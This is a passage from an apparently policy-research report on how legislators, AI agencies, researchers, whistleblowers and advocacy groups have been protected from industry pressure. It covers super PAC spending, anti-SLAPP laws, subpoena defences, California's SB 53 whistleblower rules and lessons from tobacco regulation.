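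Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising its position. She reasoned that the department could have stopped using Claude if it was worried about relying on it. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered Anthropic's challenge. That interim decision did not settle whether the designation was lawful.

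A government may choose its suppliers, so ending the contract alone would have been an ordinary commercial disagreement, but trying to cut Anthropic off from other customers went further. OpenAI benefited from the dispute, announcing its own agreement with the department within hours. However, Sam Altman publicly opposed the supply-chain label, and Microsoft supported Anthropic in court.

Anthropic was setting limits on its own product rather than making rules for the industry, so the case only loosely fits the definition of oversight. But because its opponent was the government, Anthropic had a constitutional claim that Encode lacked against OpenAI.

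## What has protected legislators and agencies

Legislators and agencies have had to rely on protections other than retaliation lawsuits, most of them developed outside AI. Anthropic could ask a court to stop the government from retaliating against it, but a legislator has no such claim against a super PAC, and an agency has none against the Congress that cuts its budget. The evidence that these protections work comes mainly from case studies, which rarely show what would have happened without them.

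### Counter-spending

After spending $8 million against Alex Bores, Leading the Future attacked no other candidate in the 2026 elections. Supporters of AI regulation partly credit the donors who came to Bores's defence. In the iceberg model, a promise of matching money weakens a threat. If a legislator expects an $8 million attack and thinks there is an even chance that allies will match it in full, the expected disadvantage falls from $8 million to $4 million. If the match is certain, it falls to zero. Allies can also use one reserve to reassure many legislators, just as an industry can use one to threaten many, as long as few are attacked at once.

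In the week of Bores's primary, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one in that race, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the group had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and that politicians no longer seemed very afraid of it. Brad Carson of Public First called the result a tactical defeat but a strategic victory. Both men want stricter AI rules. Adam Kovacevich, a technology lobbyist, dismissed such claims as spin.

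Another reason for Leading the Future to hold back was that, by the autumn, links with the technology industry could hurt a candidate. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. One of the new advertisements attacked Laurie Buckhout, a candidate in North Carolina, for having an AI super PAC's support. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, but the advertisements are easy to check.

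The network also stood to lose part of a $50 million pledge from Greg Brockman and his wife. The New York Times reported in September that Brockman would not give the full amount after an intense backlash (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). There was also less to fight about. By June, Politico reported, the White House had become more interested in regulating the most advanced models, and OpenAI had begun to support stronger safety measures in the states.

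The Bores race probably did matter, because the insider spoke before Brockman's retreat and the general-election advertising. It is harder to say whether the rival money or Bores's strong result deterred the network. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the network should have backed Bores instead, because the winner, Micah Lasher, supported a moratorium on data centres and Bores did not.

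Counter-spending is an expensive defense, and Bores lost even though his supporters spent more than twice as much as his attackers. Matching that ratio against the $20 million that Leading the Future had left in November would take more than $40 million.

It also makes legislators' safety depend on the interests of a few donors. Anthropic supplied $20 million of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised by the end of June, according to CNBC, and later gave another $20 million. Carson has fought attempts to override state AI laws, but he told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. A legislator who wrote a stricter state law might then lose Public First's support when they most needed it. So might a legislator whose bill would hurt Anthropic more than its competitors. A wider range of donors would reduce the problem, but Axios reported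 that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, had less than $400,000 in July, when Leading the Future had about $31 million.

### Caps on gifts to super PACs

Chamon and Kaplan's model predicts that limits on contributions weaken threats. In November 2024 nearly 75 per cent of Maine's voters approved such a limit for super PACs, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al*. The measure capped what anyone could give a group for independent spending on state and local elections at $5,000 a year. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Under a cap like Maine's, replacing either gift would take 5,000 donors giving the maximum.

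Two Maine political groups sued, and a federal district judge in Maine permanently blocked the cap in *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* (2025). The Supreme Court allows limits on political speech only to prevent politicians from trading favours for money, or appearing to. The judge followed *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow* in finding that gifts to groups that spend independently carry too little risk of such a trade to justify a cap. Other courts had apparently all reached the same conclusion.

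The cap's defenders replied that a politician could trade a favour for a gift to a friendly super PAC, and cited two criminal cases that alleged this. They also argued that large gifts look corrupt to the public and make officials dependent on donors instead of voters. The dependence argument is the closest to the complaint about intimidation, since a legislator who fears a super PAC is also responding to its donors. The judge did not decide whether it was correct, because Supreme Court precedent ruled it out. As the law stands, a state cannot justify a cap by showing that its legislators are afraid.

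A federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on 29 July 2026 (Miller, 2026) and does not appear to have ruled yet. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) has urged it to reject Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs. Even if Maine wins, its law will not cover elections to Congress, and it will limit gifts to groups that defend legislators as well as to those that attack them.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the caps on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, according to Skadden's *NRSC v. FEC* (2026). The ruling could help a legislator under attack in a general election, because the party can now pay for a much larger joint campaign. It will probably help less in primaries, where parties often stay neutral and where super PACs attacked both Bores and Katie Porter.

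### Disclosure

Courts are more willing to let governments make political groups name their donors, because voters have an interest in knowing who is trying to persuade them. The appeals court considering Maine's cap earlier upheld a Rhode Island disclosure law covering donors of more than $1,000.

Disclosure can expose the people who fund an attack to a backlash, though it does not prevent the attack. Brockman's retreat is the best example in AI, since the backlash could affect him only because people knew he was a donor. But publicity can also deter people with much less power. One of the groups that sued Maine said several of its small donors would stop giving if the state revealed their names.

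Leading the Future may have broken the existing rules. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission about two super PACs in the network, Think Big and American Mission. Each had paid almost all its money to a single new company, as Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* explains:

| Super PAC | Paid to one new company | Share of its spending |
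|---|---|---|
| Think Big | over $6.4 million | 96.8% |
| American Mission | over $4.1 million | 94.4% |

Both companies were Delaware corporations that registered on the same day and listed mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). By late October the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis.

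The complaint is about whom the super PACs paid, not who funded them. Federal law forbids a committee from using a shell company to hide the businesses that do its work. The Campaign Legal Center suspects that established contractors made the advertisements but did not want people to know they worked for the AI industry, or for both parties. If so, voters did not get information the law entitles them to, but the secrecy probably did little to frighten legislators. Secret donations are a bigger problem for legislators, and the network's nonprofit arm can legally accept them.

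The commission already had a backlog of hundreds of cases, NOTUS reported, so it is unlikely to settle the complaint quickly. Donors can also legally stay hidden through a primary. The Campaign Legal Center says that another group, Lead Left PAC, exploited the reporting deadlines so that voters would not learn who funded it until after the primaries, when the information is of little use to a legislator who has lost.

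### Keeping the industry at a distance

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines that the treaty's members adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and to make those meetings transparent. The guidelines also advise governments to refuse partnerships with the industry and to require officials to declare any plans to work for it.

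These rules can protect officials from pressure that depends on private contact, and can make such contact embarrassing. In Costa Rica, campaigners held a press conference to condemn the health minister's private meeting with the industry. But the rules cannot stop a company from suing. Philip Morris brought its claim against Uruguay after the country had joined the treaty.

Compliance with the guidelines has been uneven. Campaign groups compile a Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index from public reports, and the 2023 edition covered 90 countries. More countries had worsened than improved since the previous edition. A country may look worse in the index if its journalists report more contacts between officials and tobacco companies, so the rankings are less reliable than the general finding. Often, health ministries follow the guidelines while finance and trade ministries continue to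 deal with the companies.

AI regulators could copy only part of this approach. The guidelines are based on the premise that tobacco companies' interests are irreconcilable with public health, and a government can regulate cigarettes without much help from their makers, but AI officials need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. They could still publish their meetings with companies and the changes companies request to draft rules, and adopt rules about later employment. Officials who hope to work for an AI company have a reason not to offend it, though Ball's move from the White House to OpenAI doesn't show that Ball did anything improper.

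### Evidence from tobacco campaigners

A 2023 review examined 30 peer-reviewed studies of how campaigners had countered the tobacco industry's influence on policy. It grouped their methods into five main types:

| Method | Studies describing it | Example of a reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing the industry's conduct or false claims | 22 | Protests in Thailand reduced attendance at an industry conference |
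| Approaching decision-makers | 10 | A Thai ministry returned a donation from Philip Morris |
| Producing or using evidence | 10 | A study of cigarette smuggling changed legislators' minds |
| Complaints and lawsuits | 9 | A complaint in Finland led to a conditional fine |
| Mobilising allies | 8 | None separate from the other methods |

The examples are encouraging, but the review is weak evidence that the methods usually work. Only a few of the studies directly linked campaigners' actions to a policy change. Many were about places where a tobacco law had passed, and the review warns that researchers may be more likely to write about victories than defeats. That bias could make a method look much more successful than it is. For example, if a method works 30 per cent of the time, and researchers write about half of its successes but only a tenth of its failures, it would appear to work in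 68 per cent of the published cases.

Success also depended on committed officials, some of whom might have resisted the industry without help. Only four of the 30 studies described responses to the industry's legal action, and the review left out studies of how officials defended themselves. The review is more useful as a list of methods to try than as a guide to what protects a legislator or an agency.

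### Help with lawsuits

There is better evidence that governments are more willing to resist industry pressure when someone helps pay their legal costs. Uruguay was considering weaker cigarette rules until a foundation offered to help fund its defence against Philip Morris. In March 2015 Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation set up the Anti-Tobacco Trade Litigation Fund, starting with $4 million, to give poorer countries the same kind of help.

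That was less than half of the roughly $10.3 million that Uruguay's defence cost, so the fund could not have paid for many such cases. But the same money could reassure several governments, as long as companies did not sue them all. The fund's effect is hard to judge because tribunals rejected Philip Morris's claims against both Australia and Uruguay within the next 16 months, which probably discouraged other companies anyway. Such a fund also gives its donors a say in which laws get a good defence.

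Philip Morris also had to pay part of Uruguay's and Australia's legal costs. Such awards make weak claims more expensive to bring. But they come years after a government has had to hire lawyers, and a government still deciding whether to regulate cannot count on receiving one.

Some newer treaties let governments block foreign investors' tribunal claims against tobacco-control measures. They include the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which 12 countries signed in 2016, and the agreement that replaced it. Blocking a claim is stronger protection than a defence fund, but these treaties allow it for only one industry and one kind of tribunal. Other countries can still complain to the World Trade Organization, where Australia had to defend its plain tobacco packaging until 2020, and companies can still sue in national courts.

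A similar exclusion for AI would do little for American states, because xAI challenged the Colorado and Minnesota laws in US courts. Those courts' rules on legal costs are also less favourable to governments. A state that loses a constitutional case to a company must usually pay the company's legal fees, but a state that wins can recover its own fees only if the claim was frivolous or baseless. A defence fund for AI laws could reduce this financial risk, especially for cities and small states.

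### Independent budgets and secure jobs

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis and funded it through the Federal Reserve instead of annual spending bills. For more than a decade, this kept the bureau's opponents from using those bills to cut its budget, as Congress had done to AHCPR and the CDC. A trade group for payday lenders challenged the arrangement, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

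The arrangement gave the bureau less protection from a hostile president. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss its director at will. In February 2025 an acting director chosen by President Trump told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress passed a law that cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half. An independent budget also makes it harder for elected representatives to correct an agency that has overreached.

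Members of the FTC and similar commissions had more secure jobs after 1935, when the Supreme Court allowed Congress to stop presidents from dismissing FTC commissioners without good cause. The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The majority held that an agency uses executive power when it makes rules for private companies, judges cases against them or sues them, and that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but members of dozens of other commissions have probably lost the same protection.

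On the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

Congress can still make it harder for a president to control a commission, for example by requiring a supermajority of commissioners to approve any action. At least one member from the other party would then usually have to agree. That could stop a president's appointees from repealing a rule, but it could also stop a commission from making one.

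Protection from dismissal would not have prevented the earlier retreats. FTC commissioners had that protection in 1980, when Congress took away their power to restrict children's advertising as unfair. But Leaver found that state electricity commissioners with longer terms reviewed prices more often, which suggests that secure jobs make regulators bolder. *Trump v. Slaughter* is about federal agencies, so states can still offer AI regulators fixed terms and protection from dismissal if their constitutions allow it.

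The main public bodies that examine advanced AI models have little independence of their own:

| Body | Part of | Who controls its budget | Formal independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department | Congress, each year | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | None |
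| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU governments and the European Parliament, within a seven-year plan | Shares the Commission's |

The EU office is the best protected. European commissioners may not take instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament needs a two-thirds majority to remove the Commission. But the Commission also negotiates trade deals, so it might ask the office to be lenient with American companies in return for lower tariffs. In Washington and London, politicians can change the priorities of the testing bodies without passing a law.

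Outside supporters, as well as formal independence, can protect an agency. AHCPR lacked that independence but survived because doctors, insurers and researchers lobbied for it. An AI testing body might gain similar defenders if hospitals, banks and insurers came to rely on its results.

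## What has protected researchers, employees and advocacy groups

Researchers, employees and advocacy groups have more legal protection against companies than legislators have against super PACs. A critic can ask a judge to throw out a weak lawsuit, and an employee who loses a job after reporting a danger may be able to sue. But these protections work much better against some kinds of attack than others, and using them usually requires a lawyer.

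### Ending a weak lawsuit early

Anti-SLAPP laws let a defendant challenge a lawsuit over public speech before it becomes expensive. Most US states have one. California's, which helped the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) defeat X, works in four steps:

1. The defendant files a motion, normally within 60 days of receiving the lawsuit, and shows that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. There is no need to prove that the claimant wanted to silence anyone.
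2. Evidence-gathering stops until the judge has ruled, unless the judge makes an exception. In the meantime, the claimant cannot use the lawsuit to read the critic's files.
3. The claimant must show a probability of winning. The judge does not decide whose evidence is better, only whether the claimant has enough to win if a jury believed it.
4. If the claimant fails, the judge dismisses the claim and makes the claimant pay the defendant's legal fees. A defendant whose motion fails pays the claimant's fees only if the motion was frivolous or meant to cause delay.

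Suppose an anti-SLAPP motion costs $50,000 and defending the case to the end costs another $300,000. Without an anti-SLAPP law, a critic may have to spend $300,000 even on a case they are sure to win. With the law, if the critic has an 80 per cent chance of winning the motion and recovering its cost, the expected cost falls to 0.2 × $350,000 = $70,000. The critic must still find $50,000 at the start, or a lawyer willing to wait for payment.

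Even in CCDH's case, the anti-SLAPP law covered only the state-law claims, and the judge dismissed X's claim under a federal hacking law under the ordinary rules for dismissal. Several federal appeals courts refuse to apply state anti-SLAPP laws, so a company that can sue in a federal court bound by those rulings may avoid them.

These laws clearly help some people whom companies have sued. It is less clear whether they discourage companies from suing, because nobody appears to have compared the number of lawsuits against critics in states with strong and weak laws. Companies can also use the laws when they are sued. In 2003 California exempted many public-interest lawsuits and some advertising disputes from its law after its legislature found that defendants were abusing the motion.

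The European Union's 2024 directive requires member states to offer similar protection. Courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, and the claimant must show that the claim has some basis. Courts must also be able to make claimants put up money in advance for the defendant's costs. The rules apply only to cases with cross-border implications, as eucrim's *Spotlight Anti-SLAPP Directive Published* explains. Under the directive, courts must also refuse to enforce abusive judgments from outside the EU, which could help a European critic whom an American company sues in the United States.

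Most governments missed the 7 May 2026 deadline to write the EU's Anti-SLAPP Directive into national law. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) surveyed the 26 countries bound by the directive and listed only seven with final laws, including France and Sweden. Hungary had not started, and the Dutch draft changed just one rule, on advance payment of costs. On 15 July the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against 14 countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, and gave them two months to reply, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026).

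### Subpoenas from someone else's lawsuit

An anti-SLAPP law would not have helped Encode or the Midas Project against OpenAI's subpoenas. OpenAI had not sued either group, so there was no claim for a judge to dismiss. California lets some anonymous internet users recover their legal fees if they defeat a subpoena seeking their identity, but such exceptions are narrow.

In a federal case like Elon Musk's, the cheapest defence against a subpoena for documents is a written objection, which the recipient must normally send within 14 days. The recipient can then keep the documents unless the sender persuades a judge to order their release. This is how Encode could keep its papers without a ruling.

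A motion to quash asks a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena on the grounds that it demands privileged material or imposes an undue burden. It costs more than a written objection, but people ordered to testify may need one because a written objection protects only documents.

Advocacy groups can also argue that a subpoena would expose their supporters. In 1956 Alabama sued to expel the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and a state court ordered it to hand over its members' names. The NAACP refused, and the court fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), because members whose names had become public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. Private citizens had done the harm, but the Court still ruled against the state because its demand would have made the harm possible. The Court also treated the state court's order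 as government action, so a private company's subpoena can raise a constitutional question if the company asks a court to enforce it.

A federal appeals court applied this principle to private litigants in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). Couples challenging California's ban on same-sex marriage wanted internal messages from the campaign for the ban. The court held that a group must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from joining it or speaking freely. The other side must then show that the material is highly relevant and that it cannot get the information in a less harmful way. In 2021 the Supreme Court strengthened protection for donors by striking down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their biggest contributors.

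These decisions would have given Encode a good argument for withholding its donor list and its internal discussions of SB 53. The argument would have been weaker for messages to legislators, journalists and former OpenAI employees, because *Perry* protected only a campaign's private internal communications. An employee thinking of contacting an advocacy group therefore cannot be sure the conversation will stay private.

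Legal costs could also deter a group from making a good argument against a subpoena. Suppose a lawyer charges $500 an hour, an objection takes 10 hours and a contested motion to quash takes 80. For a three-person group that spends $500,000 a year, the objection would cost $5,000, or 1 per cent of its budget, and the motion $40,000, or 8 per cent. A judge can make the sender of a subpoena pay if the sender did not try to avoid an undue burden, but the recipient cannot count on this as a successful defendant can under California's anti-SLAPP law. Legislators could reduce the problem by entitling advocacy groups to legal fees when they defeat subpoenas about their political work. They would need to leave room for narrow requests, such as OpenAI's question about whether Musk had funded its critics.

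### Whistleblower protection for AI staff

California's SB 53 has given employees of the most advanced AI developers two levels of protection since January 2026. Any employee can report that the company has broken the law, for example by making false statements about its safety practices or hiding a serious incident. Only "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, can also report a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that courts may have to decide whether that definition covers only a small safety team or everyone who works on information security.

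The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. It must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and worries that employees will stay silent because they cannot estimate the harm that precisely.

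Under SB 53, employees can take these reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. A company can no longer use a contract, such as a non-disparagement agreement, to stop them. But the law does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist.

The law makes retaliation easier to prove. Under the text published by FindLaw, an employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then provide "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can block the punishment while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding. Employees who win can recover their legal fees.

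The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue above which SB 53 treats a company as a large developer. The law also does not protect contractors and outside evaluators, although companies use both to test models for danger.

SB 53's new protection would probably not have covered either of the recent disputed dismissals. Figure AI makes robots and does not appear to train models large enough for the law to apply. Ryan Beiermeister's objections to erotic material at OpenAI did not concern a catastrophic risk. Employees in similar disputes have to rely on more general laws.

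A proposed federal law would go further in several ways, and EU rules already do:

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU whistleblower rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees, with wider protection for those handling serious risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and others, including relatives who might suffer |
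| What they can report | Breaches of law and catastrophic risks | Breaches of federal law and "substantial and specific" dangers | Suspected breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
| Whether they can go public | No | No | Sometimes, usually as a last resort |
| Main remedies | Court orders, damages and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Reinstatement and back pay, with national differences |

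Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered almost the same text that month as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment does not appear to have come to a vote by early December.

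Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but object that it covers a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it, so a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They also note that a researcher at an independent testing organisation would have no protection against the AI developer, because the researcher is not the developer's employee.

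The compensation may also be too low. A researcher who earned $300,000 a year and spent a year out of work would receive $600,000 in double back pay. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up OpenAI equity worth nearly $2 million. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly, because courts have not settled whether employees can recover shares they had not fully earned.

Some whistleblower groups fear that Congress will offer these protections in exchange for overriding state AI laws. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) argued that overriding those laws would defeat much of the purpose of the protections, since employees would have fewer violations to report.

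In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. If an employee suffers after making a report, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. But according to a guide by Koivula and Koch, the protection applies only to working relationships governed by EU law, so it does not cover a researcher in San Francisco on an American contract. They add that it is unclear whether employees can report risks from models that a company uses only internally. Some countries have not properly written the directive's general protections into national law.

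Whistleblowers' reports may have more effect in the EU than in California. The EU AI Office promises to tell whistleblowers within 14 working days whether it can handle their case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In California, the Institute for Law & AI found that the emergency office that receives incident reports from companies has no clear power to make those companies change their behaviour. The attorney general, who receives employees' warnings, has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken the law.

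### Rewards and older whistleblower laws

Some older schemes pay whistleblowers as well as protecting them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Koivula and Koch report that the programme has led to over $6.3 billion in penalties since 2010. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* attributes to whistleblowers about 70 per cent of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the schemes. Neither figure shows how much of the wrongdoing officials would have found without whistleblowers.

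A comparison between industries provides better evidence. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where they could often claim a share of the money the government recovered, but only 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the size of the gap suggests that rewards bring in useful reports.

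Rewards also attract useless reports. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It gave awards to 47 people that year, mostly for information they had supplied much earlier.

None of the three AI whistleblower schemes offers a reward, and copying the SEC's formula might not achieve much in California. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation, so the SEC's share of 10 to 30 per cent would be worth $100,000 to $300,000, far less than many researchers could lose. Rewards based on fines also do not encourage people to report dangers that are still legal.

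Legal protection does not stop retaliation. In the study of corporate fraud, 82 per cent of publicly named employees said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. People who stayed anonymous may have fared better. According to Gitau and colleagues, officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law protecting employees who report fraud at listed companies. Officials often dismissed complaints because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. Congress closed that gap in 2010, but the federal AI bill would create a similar one for outside evaluators.

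### Employers, defence funds and insurance

Researchers often depend more on their employer for protection than on whistleblower law. *Alcohol industry intimidation of researchers and advocates* (Evans-Reeves and Mitchell, 2025) reports that the mere risk of a lawsuit slowed researchers down and made universities cautious about publishing work that criticised industry behaviour. Institutions with little experience of hostile records requests took much longer to answer them. Employers can help by handling such requests centrally and promising in advance to pay for a legal defence.

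The contrast between the University of Washington and Stanford suggests that university support matters, though some researchers can continue without it. Stanton Glantz had his university's support while Herbert Needleman and Nancy Olivieri did not, yet all three continued their research. Junior staff have fewer ways to continue without support.

Small advocacy groups and AI employees need outside help. Koivula and Koch describe two services for employees who are unsure what to do. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, lets them ask experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. The other, Psst, stores their encrypted information and can wait to contact them until someone else raises a similar concern. This could reduce the fear of being the only person to speak, but neither service appears to have published evidence that more people now come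 forward.

Free lawyers and defence funds could help a group that receives a subpoena. Outside money helped Uruguay resist Philip Morris, but no comparable case shows whether it would work for AI critics. A fund also has to choose whom to help, and its donors may prefer to support critics of their competitors.

Insurance would spread the cost more widely. If 200 small groups each had a 2 per cent chance per year of a legal attack costing $50,000, the average loss would be $1,000 per group per year, which most could afford. But groups have to buy cover before they are targeted. Brokers reportedly turned down the Midas Project after the OpenAI subpoenas. If many groups in the same field expect attacks, insurers may refuse them all or charge much more.

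Joint statements protect critics by making it harder to single anyone out. A petition from scientists may have helped Needleman get an open hearing, though his university was also under other pressure to hold one. Joint statements offer less protection when each signer has a lot to lose, which may be why OpenAI's current employees signed the 2024 open letter anonymously.

### Promises to people who test AI models

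Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for good-faith testing. It matters most for people outside the company, whom SB 53 does not protect. A promise not to sue would not be enough, because the company could still hinder researchers by closing their accounts.

US authorities have given researchers only partial protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not clearly cover testing AI systems for bias or dangerous advice, and it does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. In 2024 copyright officials declined to exempt research on AI's trustworthiness from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because companies' own rules were the researchers' main obstacle.

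Companies' promises would be more convincing if an independent body, such as a university panel, decided which researchers were acting in good faith. Otherwise, a company judges the conduct of the researchers who exposed its faults. Nobody appears to have measured whether companies that make such promises ban fewer researchers or receive more reports. A study could count bans and reports before and after a company changed its terms, and compare the results with those of companies that did not.

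### How targets responded to attacks

The University of Bath review is also the broadest source on how targets responded. Evans-Reeves and colleagues found four kinds of response: withdrawing, carrying on, taking precautions and fighting back. Few people withdrew. The most common response was to fight back by correcting false claims, exposing the attack, suing or going to the police. One expert who learned that a company was watching her published the times and places of her talks.

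Legal action sometimes helped researchers and advocacy groups. Researchers and campaigners in New Zealand sued an industry-paid consultant who had abused them in blog posts, and the consultant admitted the comments were untrue. A Swiss group won a case against a company that had spied on it. Colombian campaigners overturned an order that had stopped them from discussing the health effects of sugar. Other groups also sometimes helped by publicly vouching for a target's work.

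The police were less help, since the review found no reported arrests after threats, violence or burglaries. Precautions had mixed results. Some American tobacco-control groups sat in a circle at meetings and looked for unfamiliar faces, but industry spies still got in and recorded them. Some campaigners may have become safer by switching from campaigning for smoke-free laws to helping individuals quit, but the industry wanted them to make that switch.

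An unsuccessful counterattack can harm the group that launches it. One food campaign group was left demoralised and heavily in debt after its boycott of a company failed. Evans-Reeves and colleagues warn that they found little in most sources about what happened after a response, and could not tell whether responses caused the later successes. The targets who fought back may also have had better lawyers, stronger evidence or more support to begin with.

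The New Zealand case also shows a conflict between two protections. The consultant's blog posts concerned a public issue, so in California the consultant could have used the anti-SLAPP law against the researchers. The researchers might still have won, but they would have had to produce strong evidence early or risk paying the consultant's legal fees.

### Which protections have the best evidence

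Rewards have the strongest evidence because researchers have compared industries with and without them, although they bring in reports rather than preventing retaliation. Anti-SLAPP laws come next because court records show that they can end a lawsuit, while most of the other evidence comes from a few cases:

| Protection | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Comparison between health care and other industries | Moderate |
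| Anti-SLAPP laws | Court decisions ending weak suits | Moderate for people already sued, weak for preventing suits |
| Support from employers | Contrasting cases at universities | Weak to moderate |
| Objections to subpoenas | Encode kept its documents | Weak, from one case |
| Fighting back publicly or in court | Successes collected by the Bath review | Weak, because failures may go unrecorded |
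| General bans on retaliation | Many named whistleblowers still suffered | Weak and partly unfavourable |
| AI whistleblower rules in California and the EU | None yet | Adopted without direct evidence |
| The EU's anti-SLAPP directive | None yet | Adopted without direct evidence |
| Safe harbours for testing AI | None | Adopted by some companies without evidence |
| Insurance and defence funds for AI critics | None | Untested |

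The lack of evidence for the newer protections is not a reason to reject them, because legislators could not have tested AI whistleblower rules before passing any, and the burden they impose is small compared with the harm of missing a serious danger. But an employee deciding whether to report such a danger should not assume that SB 53 will work as written. California's attorney general must start publishing anonymised summaries of employees' reports in 2027, which will show how many people use the law but not how many decided not to report.
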